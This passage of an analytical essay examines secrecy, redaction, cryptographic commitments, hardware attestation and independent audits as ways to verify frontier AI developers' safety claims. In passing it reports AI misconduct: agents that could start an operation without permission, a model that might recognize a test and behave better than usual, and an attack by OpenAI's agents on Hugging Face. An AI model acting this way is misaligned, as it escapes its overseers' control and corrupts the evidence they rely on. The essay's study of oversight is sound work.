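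Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this history to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to secrecy as the main defense, because it creates a false sense of security and keeps out people who would have found the flaws. An attacker may also find a flaw that nobody has published.

Suppose a company says it can't describe the filter that stops its model from answering questions about weapons, because people would then get around it. If that is true, the filter works only as long as attackers don't understand it, and the company's assurance that the model is safe is weaker than it sounded. The company could reasonably keep the exact rules private as an extra obstacle, but it should be able to tell the public how often skilled testers who knew how the filter worked got past it. If it has never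 run that test, it has little basis for its confidence.

Security researchers also limit how long secrecy lasts. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publishes it after a delay, such as 90 days. Anthropic's hidden reports on software flaws fit this practice well, since each report becomes much less dangerous once users have installed the patch. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous longer, because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. A developer may have to withhold those instructions indefinitely, which makes it more important that a qualified outsider reads them.

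### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a less obvious argument for secrecy. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

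If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The leader chooses

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With full enmity, a lead of 0.2 therefore results in disaster 80% of the time, while a lead of 1 makes complete safety possible.

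The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams. A higher µ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Real developers know a lot about their own AI systems, so a duty to publish capabilities would move them roughly from each team knowing only its own capability to both teams knowing both. In this model, that change makes a disaster more likely when µ is 2, but less likely when µ is 1 and enmity is moderate.

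The result also depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes this assumption. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. Publicity is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. If luck plays a larger part, publicity is often safer.

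*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about laggards. People played a game of at least five rounds in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A company that learned from a rival's disclosure that it was behind might react the same way, though it would have much more to lose than a player in a short game.

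Secrecy has its own dangers in a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to limit their pace but can hide new capabilities for a while. The longer the capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Armstrong and his co-authors also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

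The race argument therefore justifies, at most, keeping information about relative progress from competitors. It doesn't justify keeping that information from a regulator that won't pass it on, or hiding how well a company's safeguards performed. The argument also sounds insincere from a company that advertises its lead to investors.

### Who decides what to remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lets a frontier developer decide what to redact, or remove, from a document before a wider audience receives it. The redactions must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the full version for five years.

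Because the law allows only "necessary" redactions, the attorney general could argue that a large developer that blacks out more than it needs to has failed to publish a compliant document, and could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law doesn't require any official to approve redactions or compare the published version with the full one, so if a redaction hides a problem, officials may have no reason to investigate it.

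The permission to redact covers only published documents. Martinez (2025) sees this as a problem for developers, who often license confidential material from other companies and promise not to disclose it. The limit helps anyone trying to check safety claims, because a company can't use the permission to black out parts of an incident report to the state.

However, SB 53 mostly requires summaries, and a summary doesn't show where something was left out. A developer that redacts an embarrassing test has to say that something is missing and why, but it can leave the same test out of a summary without explanation unless the omission makes the summary materially misleading. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring each summary to list every relevant test the developer ran, including those whose results it withholds.

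### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Companies can also argue that a disclosure law is unconstitutional. The main test so far concerns another California law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, when the developer collected it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, developers don't have to reveal a model's weights, its architecture or the full contents of its datasets.

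Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on December 29, 2025. In its request for an order blocking enforcement, xAI argued that the law was too vague, took the company's property without compensation by exposing trade secrets, and violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request in March 2026.

xAI's trade-secret argument failed largely because it lacked detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry only in general terms and hadn't shown what was special about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made it harder to believe that compliance would ruin a company. Better evidence may still strengthen the property claim, especially because the law also covers models released before it existed.

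The compelled-speech argument matters more for other information duties. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them, but courts give the government more room to regulate commercial speech. In the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. For instance, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

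Bernal then examined the law under the *Central Hudson* standard, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. This is stricter than the *Zauderer* standard, which lets the government require factual, uncontroversial statements that aren't unduly burdensome. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, but had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling therefore left the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional.

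xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California told the court that the law served an important interest in transparency, as Weld (2026) reported in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supported the state on the speech claim. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its legal fellows argues that the companies building AI systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them.

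The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case at the hearing on November 18, 2026, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

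Even if California won clearly, some safety disclosures could still be challenged. A list of data sources is factual and describes a product that people can buy. If a law made a company publish its reasons for withholding a model, the disclosure would not describe a product on sale, and it might include opinions about disputed risks. A law that required dates, test results and existing records would be easier to defend in court than one that required a company to publish a new argument.

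### Who should see which evidence

There are usually options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more sensitive details with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Belfield works out what this could involve in the period before a company starts training a frontier model.

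| Information | Main concern about publishing it | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Training dates, computing power, datasets and expected capability | Competitors might learn about costs, performance or release plans | The public, if the benefit outweighs the commercial harm; otherwise trusted actors |
| Plans for monitoring risks during training | They might reveal weak points | The public, without details that increase risk |
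| Location, owner, power source and size of computing clusters | They might reveal costs or attract cyberattacks | The public where safe; trusted actors in full |
| Protection against theft and sabotage | Attackers might exploit the details | The public learns whether it is adequate; trusted actors learn the details |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Very little | The public |

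Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already hold all this information. The proposal also gives a regulator a way to catch errors, since the figures should agree with one another. Suppose a company says it will train a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects to use 40% of that capacity. The total should be

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

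If the company reports only 10²⁶, it has either made a mistake or left out two-thirds of the training. A regulator could similarly compare the computing power, the amount of data and the capability the company expects.

The weak point in the arrangement is the trusted actor. A home government may want its own companies to win, so it is a poor judge of their leadership claims, and it can classify what it learns. An agency may also lack the staff to understand a technical file. It therefore helps to have vetted outside reviewers see the sensitive parts under confidentiality terms and publish their conclusions.

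Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a version of this for researchers, a "disclosure ladder" with four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted third parties, and delayed release, in which researchers announce that something exists and publish it when the risk has fallen. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and side effects. An AI company could likewise keep secret how it trained a model but disclose how it tested it.

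Navaie also proposes that a committee, rather than the researcher alone, decide whether to withhold material. The committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. Before approving a restriction, it would have to record who could misuse the material and how, the likelihood and size of the harm, whether a milder measure would work, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider the restriction. If someone challenged the restriction, a new committee with at least half its members new to the case would review it.

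This procedure is better than SB 53's, but companies could weaken it. Navaie lets a company's own safety team replace the outside expert when the subject involves proprietary knowledge, though claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. If the company chooses and pays that reviewer, it may pick someone likely to approve its claims. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a list of qualified reviewers and assigning them itself.

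### What a redaction record should contain

Readers can learn almost nothing from a blacked-out page unless they also get a record of the redaction, which can be short enough to publish. In a hypothetical case, a developer withholds part of a test of whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

| Element | Example entry | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | 40 test questions and the model's answers, from a set of 200 | Yes, in general terms |
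| Why | The answers contain laboratory steps that are hard to find elsewhere | Yes, as far as the reason can safely be public |
| Who has seen it | Two named outside biologists and a government laboratory | No |
| When someone will review the decision | June 1, 2027, or earlier if the steps appear in print | No |

The entry on what is missing should give quantities so that readers can work out how much the withheld material could matter. For example, if a company withheld 40 of 200 answers and the model gave dangerous help in 4 of the 160 published ones, the overall rate lies between 2% and 22%. Publishing the total number of dangerous answers would remove this uncertainty without revealing any laboratory steps.

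If a company names the people who have seen the withheld material, readers can judge whether anyone competent and independent has examined it. It helps even more if those people can say whether the material supports the company's conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has negotiated terms on redactions in its own reviews. Setting a review date for each redaction prevents a company from citing a temporary danger to withhold material permanently. SB 53's five-year rule preserves the evidence but doesn't require companies to reconsider their redactions.

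Navaie's public log would contain much of this, including the names of the committee members who approved the restriction. Naming them puts their reputations at stake and gives critics someone to question. But an attacker who read the entry "We withheld a method for making virus X spread through the air" would know what to look for, so the public entry may have to name a broad category while the regulator receives the exact one.

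### Sealing a test plan or result in advance

Outsiders can also verify some facts about a secret document without reading it. The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a document's contents without revealing them. The developer puts the document and a long random number into a public formula called a hash function, which returns a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that share one. The developer publishes the fingerprint first, and the document and random number later. Anyone can then run the formula and compare fingerprints to check that the document hasn't changed.

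The random number stops people from guessing. If a developer took the fingerprint of a test score from 0 to 100 without the random number, an outsider could discover the score by computing all 101 possible fingerprints. This would take little computing, since an ordinary laptop can fingerprint a long report in well under a second.

Anthropic used such fingerprints for its hidden reports on software flaws, but a commitment made before testing could do more to expose a pretext for restricting access. Before testing a model, a developer could seal its test plan, its launch plan and a list of the results that would lead it to restrict access. If Anthropic had done this before the hacking tests on Mythos Preview, it could now unseal the launch plan and show whether it had originally planned a public launch.

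One fingerprint can also cover thousands of test transcripts. The developer commits to all of them, and the regulator then picks which ones to open. This would strengthen the European code's requirement for randomly chosen samples, because the developer couldn't replace a bad transcript after learning which ones the regulator wanted.

A commitment proves only that a document hasn't changed since it was sealed. The document may have been false from the start, or the developer may refuse to open it. A developer could also seal one plan to release a model and another to withhold it, then open whichever looked better. A regulator could prevent this by numbering every commitment it receives and requiring the developer to open all of them to the regulator by a fixed date.

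### Letting hardware vouch for a test

A commitment doesn't show that a test took place. Some chips can help show this by running a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip takes fingerprints of what it loads and signs a statement about it with a secret key that its manufacturer installed.

For an AI test, the inputs are the model, the test questions and the program that scores the answers. The output is the score and a signed statement that this program produced it from a model and questions with the listed fingerprints. The developer doesn't have to show the tester its model, and the tester can keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass. Both sides must inspect the scoring program beforehand to make sure it doesn't leak anything.

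In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode slowed language models on a widely used AI chip by less than 7% for most typical queries, and by close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Setting up the system and agreeing on the scoring program will probably be a greater burden than the lost speed.

The main weakness is trust in the hardware. In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys of protected systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker can sign false statements. This is a serious problem for AI audits, because the developer under examination often owns the servers. A test is more convincing in a data center that neither the developer nor the tester controls.

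### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. In an AI test, the developer first commits to the model's weights, which stay secret. The developer then runs the model on a question, producing an answer and a small file that anyone can use to check that the answer came from the committed model.

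To make the proof, the developer translates the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and encodes the numbers in them as polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The checker can test the polynomials at random points instead of redoing the whole calculation, because two different polynomials rarely agree. If their highest power is one million, they can agree at no more than one million points. If the checker picks a point at random from 10³⁸ possibilities, a false calculation has at most a 1 in 10³² chance of passing that check. The developer uses further cryptography to hide the model's weights.

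Making these proofs still takes a lot of computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, made in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 test questions would take more than ten days on the same equipment. Frontier models are likely to be much larger, and a test like the British institute's simulated attack on a company network involves long chains of actions. The method is more practical for checking a small random sample of answers than for a full set of safety tests. These systems also usually round the model's numbers to make the equations manageable, so the model in the proof can differ slightly from the one the company runs.

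### What a valid proof leaves open

Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof of a test shows that the developer uses the same model outside the test. It could test one version and sell a less cautious one. To rule this out, the developer would have to attach the same kind of proof to the model's answers to real users, at least for a sample that the regulator chooses without warning.

Matching the model's weights isn't always enough. A fingerprint of the weights alone wouldn't distinguish Anthropic's public Fable 5 from its restricted Mythos, although Fable 5's filters make their risks very different. The proof would also have to cover the filters, the instructions the company gives the model and the tools the model can use. Companies change these often, so a proof may be out of date within a few months.

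The hardest thing to check is whether the test was any good. A developer can prove that its model refused all 1,000 questions about weapons even if the questions were so crude that any model would have refused them. The proof would look the same if the model had recognized the test and behaved better than usual, or if the developer had run a harder test the week before and not disclosed it. Cryptography can show that a developer followed a plan, but someone who understands the danger still has to read the plan and judge whether it was good enough.

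## Independent audits and tests

In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information examines whether a developer's claims are accurate and its practices are sound, including whether it tested the right things. Investors rely on similar audits when they trust a company's accounts without reading its ledgers. An audit works only if the auditor sees enough to catch a false claim and can report it without serious harm to itself.

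### From scope to published opinion

An audit starts with its scope, the claims and parts of the company that the auditor will examine. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that the auditor choose its own tests and standards for such a claim instead of relying only on the company's. The auditor runs those tests, repeats some of the company's, reads internal records and interviews staff. The company can then correct factual errors but shouldn't influence the conclusions. The auditor then publishes an opinion that states what it examined, how confident it is and why, and what would make the opinion out of date. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, may get the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

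Auditors can get every fact right and still mislead people if the audit's scope is too narrow, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a company's best-known chatbot may have strong safeguards while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit. It may also guard its public service well but protect its model weights so poorly that a thief could steal them and run the model without any safeguards. The proposed audits therefore cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its leaders make decisions about safety. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company has, and what the company used it for, can notice a large training run that the company didn't disclose.

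If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable to the company, as financial auditors do. An auditor can infer this more safely than the public can, because an auditor who has seen the company's logs may know that a withheld result exists.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. These organizations would gain work or influence if audits became standard. Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists applies to auditors too, which is a good reason to examine what each kind of audit could detect.

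### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how confident the auditor can be and how much it must take on trust. The costs below are their very rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts they made in January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it could detect | What it could miss | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
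| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out | Already in use |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; test logs, decision records and computing records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
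| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

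At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A company that staged its evidence carefully could get the same report as an honest one.

Second-level auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare its release checklist with what happened, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This is the first level at which auditors could expect to catch a developer that ran 20 safety tests and reported the best three. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they skipped resemble the ones they saw.

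Only the third and fourth levels, the two highest, address deliberate deception. Even a third-level audit wouldn't satisfy someone who believed that the company would cheat at every chance. The fourth level borrows from arms control, where inspectors must plan for such cheating, and would use hardware checks and cryptographic records like those that can verify secret evidence. Audits that are feasible now can catch a company that has honestly overestimated its safeguards, but they may well miss one that knowingly misstates them, so a pretext may be hard to expose. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

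Money isn't the main obstacle. An audit costing $5 million a year would take about 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as a large developer. Skilled people are harder to find. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organization struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

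A very small study suggests that independent checks are also rare in the research on which safety claims depend. Navaie looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers.

### The industry's narrower view

Developers have described a smaller role for outsiders. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, says an outside assessor can confirm the company's own work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise and staff the company lacks.

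The difference between confirming a result and testing afresh matters because repeating a bad test gives the same bad answer. If a developer's questions about biological weapons really measure general knowledge of microbes, a perfect replication will confirm a score that has little to do with weapons. The forum uses a similar example and sensibly advises companies to have outsiders review a test's design while there is still time to change it.

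The forum presents outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, and it does not cover broader audits or checks on legal compliance. Developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is defensible because testing too early or on the wrong version wastes the time of scarce experts. But a company that controls the timing can also invite assessors after it has made its decision, or only to test claims it expects to hold up.

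The forum's closest equivalent to an audit is what it calls a holistic review, in which an assessor follows the company's argument from the test results to the decision to release. A good assessor would find weak steps and unstated assumptions. But the review would test only the company's written argument, which can be strong even when the company's stated reasons are a pretext.

### METR's pilot with four developers

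From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This was more ambitious than testing one model before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains the process. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of information about how its staff used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

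METR found that internal agents could plausibly have started a small operation without permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. The assessment didn't depend on a product launch, so it could cover models that a transparency report under SB 53 would leave out.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement over some earlier agreements that required METR to submit its evaluations for review and approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response.

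Other terms favored the companies. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without a public announcement. A company missing from the list might never have received an invitation, might have declined one, or might have left after seeing an unwelcome result. The lack of an announcement removed a reputational reason to stay. METR may have had little choice, because no law required companies to take part and one that feared embarrassment for leaving could have refused to join.

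The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR promised to point out a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. It acknowledged that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the report.

### How working relationships affected the pilot

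METR disclosed that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stood by its conclusions.

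METR described leaving out unflattering claims that were weak and beside the point, as any careful writer would. The concern is that it did not mention applying the same standard to flattering claims. The decision to avoid comparisons also kept the pilot from testing leadership claims, although METR had non-public information from four competitors.

A reader who commented on METR's post described the problem well, writing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The dependence comes from access rather than money. METR doesn't accept payment for these evaluations, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. A different source of funding would do little to reduce this dependence. A legal right to access would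 do more, because a company could no longer punish a harsh report by shutting the auditor out.

Auditors also have an incentive to impress their supporters. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which it wrote for its funders, calls the pilot the "most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". In the public report, METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both statements can be true, because there had been little earlier work of this kind.

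METR has criticized a company in public even though it depends on companies for access. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed another report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because its analysis was not rigorous enough.

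A failed argument for safety should move readers back toward what they believed before they read it, but it doesn't show that the risk was high. The review does show what an audit can add to a disclosure duty, because METR could compare Anthropic's public argument with material that readers of the public report couldn't see.

### Anthropic's redactions in the autumn

METR later returned to Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up its own research. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). During the assessment, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Such a measurement helps in judging a leadership claim.

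The terms were better than the pilot's in one respect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR published its main conclusions freely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

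Readers therefore got a conclusion and a clear warning that they couldn't check most of the reasons for it. This is more troubling than it would be for a simple measurement, because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish justified the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. OpenAI had given the same two reasons in its GPT-4 report. The safety reason is plausible here, but Anthropic would have had a motive to hide the details even without it. An auditor could help by publishing how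 many of the removed items would speed up a competitor's engineers and how many would merely embarrass the company.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Auditors in most industries depend on their clients more directly than METR does, because the client chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of changing this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

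Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, some auditors probably never took the readings.

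The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, and about half of them kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, called back-checks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

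The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance.

The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, where penalties were harshest and the regulator was likely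 to act on an honest audit.

Duflo and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of the changes because most were introduced together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

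AI audits are harder than smoke measurements to check with a second team, because two competent teams can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. A second team could still rerun a random fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the model and compare the scores, which would expose an auditor who invented results or skipped the work.

Random assignment could help even with only two auditors, because it stops the company from picking the more lenient one. A harder problem is that neither firm may have the staff and expertise for the job. In 2026 METR ran the pilot, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and evaluated new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also worked with the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Changing auditors every year would waste much of what each one learned about a company, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest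 longer assignments in complex fields.

### Checking claims at random

An auditor also has to decide which claims to check. Suppose a developer's safety documents contain 50 factual claims, of which five are false. If the developer picks ten for the auditor to examine, it can pick ten true ones. If the auditor picks ten at random, the chance that all ten are true is

(45/50) × (44/49) × (43/48) × … × (36/41) ≈ 0.31.

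The auditor therefore has about a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim by checking a fifth of the claims. The developer doesn't know which claims the auditor will choose, so it can't prepare by tidying up the evidence for just a few.

| False claims among the 50 | Chance of finding at least one by checking 10 | Chance of finding at least one by checking 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
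| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 69% | 93% |

Random checks are good at catching a company that often makes false claims, but they would usually miss a single crucial lie. So auditors should always check the few claims that a decision depends on, and sample the rest. For example, if a developer restricts a model because of its hacking ability, the auditor should always check the hacking tests.

These figures also assume that the auditor recognizes every false claim it checks. If it recognizes them only half the time, the 69% falls to about 42%, so checking a few claims deeply may be more useful than checking many superficially. Sampling also can't reveal what a company left out. A failed test that the developer never mentioned isn't among the 50 claims, so the auditor would need the company's test logs to find it.

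### Audit rules in Illinois and New York

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

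Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor signed it, a large developer must each year hire an auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on site and may restrict note-taking.

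The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. One duty is to follow the developer's own safety framework, so a company with a vague framework could get a clean report without being especially safe. Another is to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor could therefore question exaggerated claims of danger as well as false assurances of safety.

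The act forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch the next year. An auditor with a reputation for leniency would have an advantage, as in Gujarat. The developer also controls publication, though it must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Under the engrossed text, even state officials who ask for the report may get a redacted version.

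*S. 10373* (2026), a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in May, would give the auditor, which it calls a verifier, a wider job. The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework and point out where the framework was too unclear to check. It would also judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful, which would fill a gap in SB 53, and report whether anything the developer had told the public or a government about catastrophic risk was inconsistent with the developer's own findings. A developer that warned legislators about one level of danger and recorded another in its files would run a real risk of exposure.

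Under the bill, the verifier would publish its own summary within 60 days of completing the report, and officials could inspect the unredacted report. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The state could also bar a verifier's employees from working for frontier developers for a period after they leave the verifier.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois act | New York bill |
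|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, from an accredited list after 2028 |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result |
| Must anyone repeat part of the work? | No | Yes, 20% of readings | No | No |
| Who releases the findings? | The auditor, to the regulator | The auditor, to the regulator | The developer, after redaction | The auditor, in a public summary |

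Neither state has adopted the most important parts of the Gujarat reforms. New York could adopt them fairly easily by choosing a verifier at random from its accredited list, paying it from a fund that developers contribute to, and having a second verifier repeat some of the tests.

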